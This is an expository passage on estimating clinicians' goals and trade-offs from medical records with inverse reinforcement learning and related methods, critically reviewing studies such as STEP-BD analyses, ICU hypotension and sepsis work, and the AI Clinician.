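Another approach keeps the goal simple and estimates how often clinicians achieve it. Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, consider a single choice between two treatments that affects two outcomes, *Y* and *Z*, with higher values better for both. They assume that clinicians try to maximise the patient's utility:

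utility = *ωY* + (1 − *ω*)*Z*

The weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1 and is a trade-off weight in another form. If *Y* is −1 for a missed case, *Z* is −1 for an unnecessary treatment, and both are otherwise 0, then *k* = *ω*/(1 − *ω*). A *k* of 7 corresponds to an *ω* of 0.875, and a *k* of 3 to 0.75.

Clinicians do not always find the best treatment. For a patient with characteristics *x*, they choose it with this probability:

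expit(*xβ*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*xβ*))

The coefficients *β* describe which patients are more likely to get the best treatment. Under this rule, unlike the maximum-entropy rule, a clinician may be as likely to choose wrongly when one treatment is much better as when the two are nearly equal.

The estimation has four steps.

1. Use regression on the patients' recorded outcomes to predict *Y* and *Z* under each treatment, given the patient's characteristics.
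2. Take a grid of values of *ω* from 0 to 1. For each value, work out which treatment gives each patient the higher predicted utility.
3. Mark each recorded decision as a match (*m* = 1) if the clinician chose that treatment and as a mismatch (*m* = 0) otherwise. Then use logistic regression to find the *β* that best predicts the matches.
4. Keep the pair of *ω* and *β* with the highest pseudo-likelihood.

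The pseudo-likelihood multiplies one term for each patient:

L(*ω*, *β*) = Π e^(*xᵢβ* × *mᵢ*) / (1 + e^(*xᵢβ*))

Each term is the probability of a match if the decision matched the estimated best treatment, and the probability of a mismatch if it did not. The likelihood is called "pseudo" because it uses estimated best treatments in place of the true ones. A grid is necessary because a small change in *ω* either leaves a patient's best treatment unchanged or switches it, so the function has jumps and the usual optimisation methods do not work.

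In a more flexible version, *ω* also depends on the patient's characteristics, through a second set of coefficients. Searching a grid would then take too long, so the method takes a random walk through possible coefficients and keeps the best set it finds.

The method worked well on simulated data that met its assumptions. When the true *ω* was 0.25 and clinicians chose the best treatment 80% of the time, estimates from 100 patients averaged 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05. When clinicians did so only 60% of the time, estimates from 100 patients averaged 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.24, but estimates from 500 patients averaged 0.25.

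### Antidepressants for bipolar disorder

Luckett and colleagues then applied the method to STEP-BD, a large American study of bipolar disorder, using the part in which clinicians chose treatments as they normally would. Antidepressants may relieve depression in these patients but can also set off manic episodes, so the researchers examined how clinicians weighed depression (*Y*) against mania (*Z*).

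The table shows three versions of the model. Lower symptom scores are better.

| Version | Average weight on depression (*ω*) | Average chance that clinicians chose the best treatment | Depression score | Mania score | Gain in estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | – | – | 2.480 | 0.868 | – |
| Same *ω* and same chance for all patients | 0.039 | 43.1% | 2.336 | 0.857 | 1.8% |
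| Same *ω*, chance varies | 0.039 | 44.0% | 2.324 | 0.838 | 3.9% |
| Both vary | 0.334 | 44.8% | 2.321 | 0.804 | 8.3% |

All three learned policies had better estimated scores than usual care on both outcomes. The simplest policy tended to withhold antidepressants from patients with a history of substance abuse, which looks sensible because these patients had worse symptoms of both kinds when they took them. But the gains in outcome scores depend mostly on the first step, which learns from patients' outcomes, so they are weak evidence that the method found the right weights. The utility gains are even weaker evidence, because each version measures its gain with its own estimated utility function.

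The weights were also unstable. In a second analysis, which weighed depression against side effects, the simplest version put a weight of 0.60 on depression. Letting the chance that a clinician chose the best treatment vary between patients lowered that weight to 0.10 on the same data. In an earlier version of the paper, which used fewer patient characteristics, Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017) found that the same change lowered it from 0.80 to 0.03.

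The most puzzling result is the chance that clinicians chose the best treatment, which was below 50% in every version of both analyses. When this chance is the same for all patients, the best fit for each *ω* is simply the share *m* of decisions that match its recommendations. The log-likelihood for *n* patients is then:

*n* × [*m* log *m* + (1 − *m*) log(1 − *m*)]

The fit is best when the match rate, *m*, is furthest from 50% in either direction, so a match rate of 43.1% fits as well as one of 56.9%. The search selected an *ω* of 0.039 because clinicians went against its recommendations more consistently than they followed those of any other weight. That makes it hard to interpret this value as what clinicians or their patients wanted. The clinicians may have known things that the record left out, or the regressions may have misjudged which treatment was best.

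### When two outcomes always conflict

The same symmetry can make the goal impossible to determine. Suppose that treatment always improves *Y* and always worsens *Z*, and that clinicians treat 70% of patients regardless of their characteristics. They may care only about *Y* (*ω* = 1) and choose the best treatment 70% of the time, or care only about *Z* (*ω* = 0) and choose the best treatment 30% of the time. Under both explanations, each treated patient contributes a factor of 0.7 to the pseudo-likelihood and each untreated patient contributes 0.3. The two therefore fit equally well, even though the first would lead a system to treat everyone and the second would lead it to treat no one.

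Luckett and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. Their proof that the data determine the weights requires, among other things, that any wrong set of weights leads to the same treatment as the true set for some patients and a different treatment for others. They also show that it is enough for clinicians to do better than a coin toss for every patient. That would favour the first explanation here, and it seems reasonable for trained doctors, but the developer has to assume it rather than learn it from the data. The STEP-BD estimates do not support it, since the average chance could not be 43% to 49% if the chance were above 50% for every patient.

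In STEP-BD the two main outcomes did not always conflict, because patients with a history of substance abuse did worse on both when treated. The weaker conditions of the proof may therefore still hold. But in many medical decisions the outcomes conflict more consistently. For example, a blood thinner generally lowers the risk of clots and raises the risk of bleeding.

### Doctors' preferences and patients' preferences

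The composite-outcome method treats clinicians' decisions as noisy evidence of what patients want. Its inputs describe the patient, and it has no term for the individual clinician, so it can only attribute a doctor's unusual tolerance for risk to that doctor's patients or count it as error.

Suppose Doctor A (*k* = 7) sees mostly insured patients and Doctor B (*k* = 3) sees mostly uninsured ones. Even if all the patients want the same thing, the flexible version will estimate that insured patients worry more about missed disease. Something similar could have happened in STEP-BD, where insurance had the largest coefficient in the main analysis's formula for patients' weights (4.26, standard error 3.24). Luckett and colleagues found strong statistical evidence that the weights differed between patients (*p* < 0.001), but the test cannot show whether the difference came from the patients or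 their doctors.

If A and B instead see equal numbers of the same kinds of patients, they disagree about every patient whose risk is between 12.5% and 25%. Any *k* from 3 to 7 matches half of the decisions about these patients and all of the decisions about everyone else, so all these weights fit equally well. If A sees more patients than B, the best fit is A's weight of 7. The method then counts B's decisions about patients in this range as errors, although B made none.

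A developer could add the clinician's identity to the inputs, which leads towards methods that sort clinicians into groups. Adding identity would not help with mistaken beliefs that most clinicians share. If doctors overestimate how often antidepressants cause mania, they will prescribe these drugs less, and the method may lead the developer to conclude that their patients are especially anxious to avoid mania.

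### Counterfactual IRL

Most treatment involves a series of decisions, and IRL then needs to know what would have happened if the doctor had chosen differently at each step. Bica and colleagues build these "what if" predictions into the reward function. In their main example, a doctor decides at each visit whether to treat a tumour:

reward = *w*₁ × (predicted tumour size) + *w*₂ × (predicted side effects)

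Both predictions are for the next visit, given the patient's history and the action being considered. Both weights are negative because smaller predicted values are better. If *w*₁ is larger in magnitude than *w*₂, the doctor is treating aggressively.

The method starts with random weights and finds the best policy for them. It estimates how much tumour growth and how many side effects that policy would produce over time, and compares these totals with the doctors'. It then changes the weights to favour the doctors' results over those of the policies it has tried, and repeats until the totals are close.

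Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so a simple model might associate treatment with bad outcomes and wrongly predict that treating a patient makes the outcome worse. Bica and colleagues therefore use a prediction model that corrects for the effect of a patient's history on treatment. The correction works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

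In a simulation with 10,000 patient histories and true weights of −0.3 and −0.7, the method came closest to the true weights over ten runs. A version without the correction ranked the weights correctly, but its estimates varied much more, and a version that also ignored the patient's history failed. The simulated doctors came from a learning algorithm trained on the true reward, so the test does not show what happens when doctors share a bias.

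Bica and colleagues also applied the method to antibiotic decisions for 6,631 intensive care patients. The learned policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' actions. Lowering the patient's temperature received the greatest weight, followed by the white blood cell count, which fits medical guidelines.

It is less clear that these weights describe a goal. Doctors look at temperature largely because fever is a sign of infection, and they want to treat the infection. A system that optimized the inferred reward, and could prescribe paracetamol as well as antibiotics, might bring down the fever without treating the infection. Bica and colleagues present the weights as a description of how doctors effectively behave, and do not assume that doctors reason this way.

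### Inverse decision modelling

Doctor C's case suggests fitting mistaken beliefs as well as goals. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a framework for this. The investigator lists everything that could shape a decision, including the reward function, beliefs about the disease and limits on how well the doctor processes information. The investigator then fixes some of these and infers the rest from the records. Ordinary IRL is the special case that infers the reward and assumes everything else is ideal.

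Their own model has three measures of imperfection. Flexibility is how readily a doctor moves away from default choices towards the best action. Optimism is how far the doctor's beliefs lean towards a favourable view of the world, for example by overrating how informative a test is. Adaptivity is how easily the doctor accepts a large change of belief.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the model on simulated doctors who could order another test or stop and give a diagnosis. Each test was right 70% of the time and deducted 1 point. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 36. Half of the patients were sick, so the chance of disease was 84% after two positive tests in a row and 93% after three.

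An unbiased doctor in this simulation waited for three positive tests before declaring the patient sick. Two biased doctors stopped after two. One overreacted to the test results, while the other read them correctly but needed less evidence before stopping. Ordinary IRL could not distinguish between these two doctors. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a correct one, but ordinary IRL estimated it at 2.7 times for the first doctor and 2.6 times for the second. It attributed the effects of both biases to a lack of concern about wrong diagnoses, much as it would attribute C's misreading to a low *k*. Inverse decision modelling correctly distinguished the two doctors.

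However, its experiments inferred biases with the true reward function already fixed, rather than inferring the goal and the biases together. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can learn anything useful from behaviour without some assumptions about the person behaving, and other researchers have proved this limit in general terms.

Inverse decision modelling with a fixed goal can present a doctor's preference as an error, which is the reverse of the problem that ordinary IRL has with C. Suppose an investigator assumes that every doctor has a *k* of 7. Doctor B, who really has a *k* of 3, treats only above a 25% risk. The investigator would infer that B judges every risk at half its true size, because half of 25% is 12.5%, the treatment threshold for a *k* of 7.

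Jarrett and colleagues applied their framework to 1,737 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where the decision was whether to order a brain scan. They set the penalty for a scan at 1 and the reward for reaching 90% certainty at 2.5. With these values, clinicians appeared less prone to optimism with women, patients over 75 and carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. This may well be true, since age and the variant are known risk factors. But if clinicians instead valued certainty more for these patients, that preference could have appeared in the analysis as a difference in beliefs.

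### Low blood pressure and later work

Adversarial IRL trains two models against each other instead of specifying a choice rule. A discriminator learns to distinguish doctors' recorded decisions from those of a candidate policy, while the policy learns to make decisions that the discriminator classifies as the doctors'. The discriminator's scores provide the reward. Srivatsan Srinivasan and Finale Doshi-Velez used this approach in 2020 to look for clinicians' goals in treating hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) in intensive care. Jarrett and colleagues class this study among methods that match the overall distribution of doctors' behaviour. A policy that matches this distribution perfectly will also reproduce the doctors' habitual mistakes, and the reward that produced it will favour those mistakes.

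Doshi-Velez's later work on hypotension took a different direction. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, with Doshi-Velez as senior author, looked for a few situations in which clinicians made very different choices. Their method then traced the effects of those choices and made recommendations only for those situations. It uses disagreement between doctors to compare treatments, and does not require the doctors to share a goal.

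Other researchers ask people for their preferences directly. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study, contrasts IRL, which infers preferences from past decisions, with methods in which doctors and patients state how much they care about cost, effectiveness and side effects.

The exponential choice rule is now used much more widely, because developers tune language models with a version of it. People compare two answers, and a reward model learns a score for each, on the assumption that the odds of preferring an answer rise exponentially with its score. If 70% of doctors prefer a plan that treats the patient and 30% prefer one that does not, the first plan scores higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Like the 70% that a cloned policy learns, this difference does not show why the doctors disagreed. Asking for comparisons gives cleaner data than medical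 records, but it does not remove Doctor C's problem.

### Whether IRL can improve on the records

Riachi and colleagues object that treating medical records as examples of optimal behaviour undermines the aim of finding better treatment. A system could not improve on doctors who already made the best decisions, and if their decisions were not the best, the goal inferred from them may be wrong.

One response is to learn only from patients who did well. Riachi and colleagues point out that this would remove many of the sickest patients, so the system would learn least about the cases where help matters most. It would also include poor decisions that turned out well by luck.

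A better reply is that IRL does not need clinicians to be nearly optimal, as long as their mistakes are random. Simulations by Luckett and colleagues support this. When clinicians chose the best treatment only 60% of the time, their patients' average utility was 0.38, while the best possible policy reached 1.90. The policy learned from 500 of these patients reached 1.88. The clinicians chose well enough for the method to infer their goal, and it used the recorded outcomes to learn how to achieve that goal.

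The objection is much stronger when doctors share a mistake. A system trained on a hundred doctors like C would infer a *k* of about 2.2 and then apply it more consistently than any of them. Riachi and colleagues offer a more modest defence of IRL, which partly holds even in this case. They argue that a safe policy should not depart far from current practice, so the right reward function is probably close to one that explains current practice, and IRL can supply a first draft. Clinicians could then check whether a weight of 2.2 is what they meant. Doctors like C would say it isn't, which would be the first sign that they had been misreading the risk.

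## Sorting clinicians by goal or by quality

A developer who infers one goal from many clinicians' records has to decide how to handle the clinicians who don't fit it. Doctors B and C, for example, both leave a patient with a 20% risk untreated, B because of a lower trade-off weight and C because of a misreading. Some methods treat such unusual decisions as evidence of a different goal and learn a separate reward function for the doctors who make them. Others treat them as evidence of worse care and remove the records or give them less weight.

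Both approaches drop the assumption that all the records come from one kind of expert. Ejilemele notes in *Modeling Diverse Treatment Policies from Observational Health Data* that clinical data typically violate this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) gives reasons to expect clinicians' goals to differ. Oncologists may balance treatment intensity against toxicity differently, or gather different amounts of evidence before committing to a plan, and each of these policies may be defensible. Researchers would have to compare clinicians on similar patients to establish that these differences exist.

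### Grouping clinicians by goal

The records aren't labelled with each doctor's goal, so a method that groups the records by goal has to estimate the groups and their goals together. The usual tool is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current estimate of each group's goal to calculate the probability that each record came from each group. The maximisation step then re-estimates each group's goal, weighting each record by those probabilities.

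Suppose the current estimate has two groups of equal size, with weights of *k* = 7 and *k* = 3. Both follow the maximum-entropy choice rule with a consistency of *α* = 5. At a 20% risk, doctors in the *k* = 7 group treat 95% of the time and those in the *k* = 3 group 27% of the time. If a record shows an untreated patient at this risk, the probability that it came from the *k* = 3 group is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.05), or about 94%. A second untreated patient of the same doctor, at the same risk, raises it to 99.6%. With the first record alone, the maximisation step would count it as 0.94 of a record when refitting the *k* = 3 group and as 0.06 when refitting the other. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

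Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, add constraints that all the groups share. For example, two oncologists might weigh survival against side effects differently, but neither would exceed a drug's toxicity limit. For states that no expert entered, the method tests whether forbidding one would make the recorded behaviour more probable. Forbidding a state improves the fit if the state would have been attractive but everyone avoided it. The method keeps adding constraints until the improvement becomes too small.

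The evidence so far comes from a toy problem. Shah and colleagues simulated travellers crossing a small grid with water that nobody could enter. Ten routes favoured grass and ten favoured rocks. The method recovered both preferences and the ban on water, but it also marked some ordinary tiles as forbidden because no route happened to cross them. In medicine, it could similarly mark an acceptable but uncommon treatment as forbidden.

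The developer also has to choose the number of groups in advance, and comparing how well the different choices fit the data may not help much. When Shah and colleagues fitted one group to routes that came from two, the average log-likelihood per route was −203.73, against −203.70 with two groups. They report the gain as statistically significant over 50 simulated datasets, but a developer usually has only one dataset. Over 20 routes, the gain makes the data about twice as probable under two groups as under one. The second group adds five parameters (four weights and the group's share), and under the Akaike information criterion, a standard guard against overfitting, the data would have to be about 150 times as probable to justify adding them.

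Some evidence from real patients suggests that grouping helps prediction. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) compared a method that assumes one reward function with a version of it that uses EM to assign patients' histories to several reward functions. Both predicted treatment decisions for patients at risk of septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection. Grouping raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.63 to 0.78 on the intensive care database MIMIC-III and from 0.70 to 0.80 on records from the Mayo Clinic. On records from Christiana Care, another American health system, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.61.

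These results suggest that the records contain several patterns of behaviour, but these patterns don't necessarily reflect different goals. C's misreading looks like a *k* of 2.2 in the records, so EM with two groups would place C with B. The group's estimated weight would probably fall between 2.2 and 3. If a hospital offered its doctors a "risk-tolerant" version of the system based on this group, that version would combine B's values with C's mistake.

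### Pruning departures from the consensus

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) instead fit a single goal to all clinicians, treat large departures from it as poor decisions, and fit the goal again without those decisions. They used records from a Boston hospital's intensive care units in the MIMIC-IV database, covering 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis. For each condition, they sorted patients' vital signs and laboratory results into 200 states, with four possible actions for hypotension and five for sepsis.

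1. Fit a reward function to all the histories with maximum-entropy IRL. Each state gets a reward between −1 and 1.
2. At every step of a history, calculate the expected reward of the next state under the best available action and under the action that the clinicians took. The difference is the reward lost at that step.
3. Score the whole history as e^(−average loss). A history that always follows the fitted optimum scores 1, and one that loses an average of 0.2 per step scores 0.82.
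4. Rank the histories, drop the worst half, and fit the reward function again to the rest.

Bovenzi and colleagues drop whole histories because they expect that a patient who received a few identifiably poor decisions also received others that the first fit missed. They report similar trends when they keep 20% or 80% of the histories instead.

For example, suppose that Doctor A saw 70% of the patients and Doctor B the other 30%, and that the first fit gives a weight of about 5, between A's 7 and B's 3. For a patient with a 20% risk, the expected harm is then 0.8 with treatment and 1.0 without. A treats this patient and has no loss, but B does not treat and has a loss of 0.2. A has small losses on patients with risks between 12.5% and 16.7%, whom A treats even though treatment has the higher expected harm under the fitted weight. But if patients' risks are evenly spread, B's average loss is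 four times A's. Pruning will therefore remove B's patients disproportionately and move the second fit towards A's weight, even though B made no errors.

The cut-off makes this worse, since the method always labels half of the patients' histories as suboptimal and drops them, even if every clinician in the hospital is excellent.

Bovenzi and colleagues found that pruning removed similar shares of patients from most demographic groups, though it removed a larger share of Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis. Among hypotension patients, the potential reward gain from the consensus treatment was larger for Black patients than for White patients (by 0.0098), for patients on Medicaid than for those on Medicare (by 0.0111), and for single patients than for married ones (by 0.0138). In their introduction, they report the uneven effects for sepsis, but their statistical tests found them only for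 hypotension. They suggest that hypotension has fewer fixed treatment protocols, which leaves more room for bias.

That may be right, and it would fit other research on racial disparities in care. But the differences are about half a percent of the reward scale, and the reward comes from the consensus. About 86% of the hypotension patients were White, so the consensus mostly describes how clinicians treated White patients. If some Black patients had different needs that the 200 states do not capture, appropriate care for them would also look like a departure from the consensus.

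Bovenzi and colleagues checked one independent measure of quality, death in hospital, and it gives the method little support. Patients whose histories the method dropped were not significantly more or less likely to die in hospital, for either condition. Death is a crude measure, and patients arrived in different states of health, so this does not show that the dropped care was good. Histories with low scores did tend to end in states with low rewards, but those rewards came from the same IRL procedure as the scores, so they are not an independent check.

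### Grading decisions instead of discarding them

A treatment history with one bad decision may also contain many good ones, so other methods keep the imperfect records and grade them. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in two phases. The first sorts clinicians' policies from optimal to nonoptimal, using adversarial imitation learning and a sample selection scheme. The second builds a reward function and uses reinforcement learning to look for a policy better than the clinicians' own.

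Islam grades individual decisions using patient outcomes. A history counts as "expert" if the patient avoided septic shock, regardless of who the clinicians were. Each decision's weight is the product of two numbers.

- The first is credit for the outcome. A model that predicts shock gives each history a quality score, and the method spreads that score over the history's decisions so that similar actions for similar patients get similar credit.
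- The second is how far experts and non-experts part at that point. The method finds the 15 most similar moments in histories that ended well and the 15 most similar in histories that ended in shock, then compares what the clinicians did. If 12 of the 15 treated in both sets, the decision counts as routine. If 12 treated in one set and 5 in the other, it counts as critical. Patients who were already at risk before treatment form a separate comparison from those who were not.

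The method learns treatment patterns from the successful histories and adjusts the reward function so that these histories score higher than the failed ones.

This raised the F1 score over the strongest earlier method's from 0.84 to 0.86 on the Mayo records and from 0.67 to 0.68 on Christiana Care's, and left it at about 0.94 on MIMIC-III. These scores measure agreement with recorded treatment, so they cannot show that patients would do better. In one case from Christiana Care, the learned policy recommended treatment 65 minutes after the patient arrived, about seven hours before the clinicians gave any. Islam interprets this as a faster response to early warning signs. But a policy with a larger *k* would also have recommended treatment earlier, even if it was no better than the clinicians at detecting those signs.

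The definition of failure has a similar problem because it partly measures the doctor's treatment threshold rather than the quality of care. In the records, a patient counts as having had septic shock if their blood pressure stayed low or if they received any vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, provided that the diagnosis codes agreed. A doctor who starts vasopressors at a lower level of risk can therefore have more "failures" than a colleague who treats identical patients but waits until the risk is higher.

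### Learning from clinicians with better outcomes

A simpler approach is to rank the clinicians by their patients' results and copy only the best. A 2018 evaluation tested this with inpatient records from an American academic hospital. For each of 1,822 clinicians, the researchers compared 30-day patient mortality with the rate expected for those patients. They classed 397 clinicians as low-mortality and 110 as high-mortality. For six common reasons for admission, they trained order recommenders on matched patients from each group and on patients of all the clinicians. They then compared the suggested orders with clinical guidelines.

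| Source of the order list | Patients used for training | Agreement with guidelines (AUROC) | Agreement with orders in cases that went better than expected (mean AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 5,230 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 1,046 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hospital order sets | – | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

Learning from all clinicians worked better than learning only from those with the best results. The most obvious explanation is the amount of data, since the unfiltered group had five times as many patients. The researchers describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, because a select group may have fewer bad habits but gives noisier estimates. Islam made a similar comparison between weighted training on successful histories alone and on all histories. Adding the rest raised the F1 score from 0.85 to 0.87 on MIMIC-III, the largest of the three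 datasets, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.63 on Christiana Care's records.

The mortality ranking may also have failed to identify the best clinicians. It adjusts only for recorded risk, so a doctor who takes the hardest cases may look worse if the record omits what makes them hard. In *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning*, Knecht, Zink and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the causal effect of being assigned to a particular provider. Quasi-random assignment would make such rankings fairer still.

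A companion study, *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018), compared services within a hospital rather than individual clinicians. It learned order patterns from a university teaching service, where trainees work in teams with senior physicians, and from a service staffed only by fully qualified (attending) physicians. Practice varied somewhat between the two, but the top suggestions learned from each were similar and agreed with guidelines.

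These results are a good reason for a developer who wants a list of standard orders for pneumonia not to filter clinicians at all. They are much weaker evidence about decisions near a treatment threshold. If one service orders a scan for 60% of its patients and another for 30%, the scan may be near the top of both lists. The lists would then match even if the services differed greatly in risk tolerance or skill. A large difference between the lists would have shown that the groups practise differently, but not which group had better judgment.

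### One minority, two diagnoses

If most of the doctors in a dataset resemble A, grouping and pruning make opposite mistakes.

| Doctor | What differs from the majority | Grouping by goal | Pruning by consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Trade-off weight | Gives B a separate goal (right) | Tends to remove B's records (wrong) |
| C | Reading of the risk | Puts C with B (wrong) | Tends to remove C's records (right) |

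If most doctors instead misread the risk as C does, pruning will tend to remove A, the only one of the three who shares the majority's values and reads the chart correctly.

Comparing how well the two methods fit the data can't show which is right. Adding a group never lowers the best fit a model can reach, whether the extra group consists of cautious doctors or mistaken ones. Pruning improves the fit almost automatically, because it removes the histories that fit worst. The remaining histories will look more consistent even if the discarded ones came from the hospital's best doctors.

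Some researchers would judge quality by consistency rather than consensus. In a comparison of models trained on different acute-care clinicians' labels, majority voting consistently produced suboptimal models, while a consensus of only the "learnable" sets of labels usually produced the best. This approach removes clinicians whose judgments are erratic, but it would not remove C, whose bias is consistent and therefore very easy to learn.

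The best defence of pruning is that it ranks histories by how much reward they lose. With a fitted *k* of 5, B loses 0.2 units by not treating a patient with a 20% risk, while a doctor who does not treat a patient with an 80% risk loses 3.8. Reasonable people tend to disagree about patients near the threshold, where the losses are small, and gross errors lose much more. This strongly supports dropping the worst 2% or 5% of histories, but only weakly supports dropping half. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have no clear consensus and that pruning after a poor first fit can remove relevant data. They suggest removing fewer histories in each of several rounds, or removing only those that rank near the bottom every time the method runs from a new random start.

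Defenders of grouping can reply that it keeps all the evidence. A group's members can still reject the weight inferred for them, whereas pruning would remove their records before they could be consulted. Shared constraints could also rule out some indefensible behaviour without requiring every doctor to have the same values. This reply seems stronger when groups contain identifiable clinicians, because they can be asked what they were trying to achieve. Shah and colleagues instead group routes, and Islam groups patients' histories.

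Another option is to model preference and competence separately, as *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes for clinicians who override an AI system's recommendations. In its example, the system recommends starting a heart failure drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug alone, and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts because she accepts 95% of what the system suggests. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the internist's answer gives much evidence about whether the drug is a good idea.

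Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types according to their cause: information missing from the record, genuine disagreement, lack of time or staff, a local protocol, and lack of skill or confidence. Only genuine disagreement should change the system's reward function. Overrides caused by a lack of skill should instead update a separate estimate of that clinician's capability. The probability that a clinician accepts a recommendation is then:

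P(accept) = 1/(1 + e^(−*β* × advantage))

The advantage is how much better the recommendation is than the clinician's default action. *β* has the same role as *α* in maximum-entropy IRL, except that it rises with the clinician's estimated capability for that kind of decision. When *β* is 0, the clinician's choice is random and has no effect on the reward function.

Clinicians do not label their overrides, so the system has to infer the type. Singh and colleagues describe a case in which 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override a sound recommendation because they doubt their own skill, and they want the system to keep recommending it. Suppose the system estimates capability from the overrides alone. If the recommendation is right, the formula has to treat the 35 as choosing at random, and the probability that they all override is 1 in 2³⁵. If it is wrong, the formula has to treat the other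 15 as choosing at random, and the probability that they all accept is 1 in 2¹⁵, so the wrong explanation fits the overrides about a million times better. To reach the right explanation, the system would need outside evidence of skill, which Singh and colleagues seek in patients' later outcomes. Their framework is still being validated.

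## Training on patient outcomes instead of clinicians' choices

If developers need patients' outcomes to tell skilled clinicians from unskilled ones, they could train the system directly on those outcomes, which are the main reason treatment decisions matter to patients. On this view, developers don't need to know why clinicians disagree. The disagreement is useful because it leads to similar patients receiving different treatments, and developers can compare the results.

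Suppose doctors A, B and C each see many patients with a 20% risk of disease. A treats them. B does not because B has a lower trade-off weight, and C does not because C misreads the risk. B's and C's decisions are equally informative, because both leave untreated patients who can be compared with A's treated ones. Training on outcomes can also correct a mistake that most doctors share. If 70% of doctors treat patients with an 8% risk because they overestimate it, the outcomes of the other doctors' patients will show how little harm results from not treating. Copying, IRL and pruning would all tend to preserve such a mistake.

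Information missing from the records can bias the comparison. If C left patients untreated because they looked well, those patients would probably have done better than A's anyway, and treatment would seem less useful than it is. The doctors also have to disagree sometimes, because if they all treat every patient, the records don't show what happens without treatment.

### Offline reinforcement learning

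Offline reinforcement learning extends this idea to a series of decisions. It uses past records to learn a policy that maximises reward, without trying actions on new patients.

1. Divide each hospital stay into steps of, say, four hours, and record the patient's state *s* and the treatment *a* at each step.
2. Give each step a reward, *r*.
3. Estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each treatment in each state. This is the total reward to expect from giving that treatment now and the best treatments afterwards.
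4. Go through the recorded steps repeatedly, each time moving the estimate towards a target:

   target = *r* + *γ* × (value of the best treatment in the next state)

5. In each state, recommend the treatment with the highest value.

The discount factor, *γ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose the current estimate for giving fluids is 40, the step brought no reward, and the patient moved to a state where the best treatment is worth 60. With *γ* = 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, so the estimate rises.

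The method can combine good decisions from different patients' records. If one doctor handles the first few hours well and another handles recovery well, the learned policy can follow the first doctor early on and the second during recovery. But always choosing the treatment with the highest estimated value favours treatments whose value is overestimated, and Riachi and colleagues note that overestimates are common for treatments that doctors rarely gave in a particular state. Conservative Q-learning, a newer method, reduces these overestimates by lowering the estimated values of such treatments.

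Riachi and colleagues also describe an early system for treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. The reward deducted points for organ failure, and the learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated these patients aggressively, but the patients still scored badly because they were so ill. The records had no equally sick patients who went without treatment, so nothing in the data showed that withholding it would be worse.

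### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained the best-known system of this kind, the AI Clinician, to choose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). The dataset covered 96,000 American intensive care patients, with 48 variables for each, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards. The researchers grouped patients' states in 500 different ways, learned a policy for each grouping, and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound.

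Komorowski and colleagues reported that the system's treatments had a reliably higher value, on average, than the doctors' treatments. In a separate validation group, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations. When doctors departed from the recommendations, they gave more fluid and less vasopressor than recommended on average, according to *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*.

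These results come entirely from past records. Patients who respond well to ordinary doses may be more likely both to receive the treatment the policy recommends and to survive, so the low mortality is weak evidence that the policy would save lives. Riachi and colleagues add that estimates of a new policy's value depend on the few patients whose doctors happened to choose the treatments it recommends.

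Imperial later registered an observational study, *AI Clinician XP2*, to run the system in real time in intensive care with 64 participants. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but its registry entry still listed its status as unknown in June 2026.

### What a survival reward leaves out

Riachi and colleagues point out that a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death does not account for other aims, such as a shorter stay or a lower cost. It also ignores side effects and disability, so the reward is +100 whether a patient recovers fully or leaves hospital on permanent dialysis.

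Suppose records show exactly what two drugs do. Of every 100 patients given drug X, 10 die and 12 survive but need permanent dialysis. With drug Y, 13 die and 4 survive but need permanent dialysis. A death counts as 100 units of harm, and the developer has to decide how many units to assign to permanent dialysis.

| Harm of permanent dialysis | Total harm with X | Total harm with Y | Recommended drug |
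|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (survival only) | 1,000 | 1,300 | X |
| 25 | 1,300 | 1,400 | X |
| 50 | 1,600 | 1,500 | Y |

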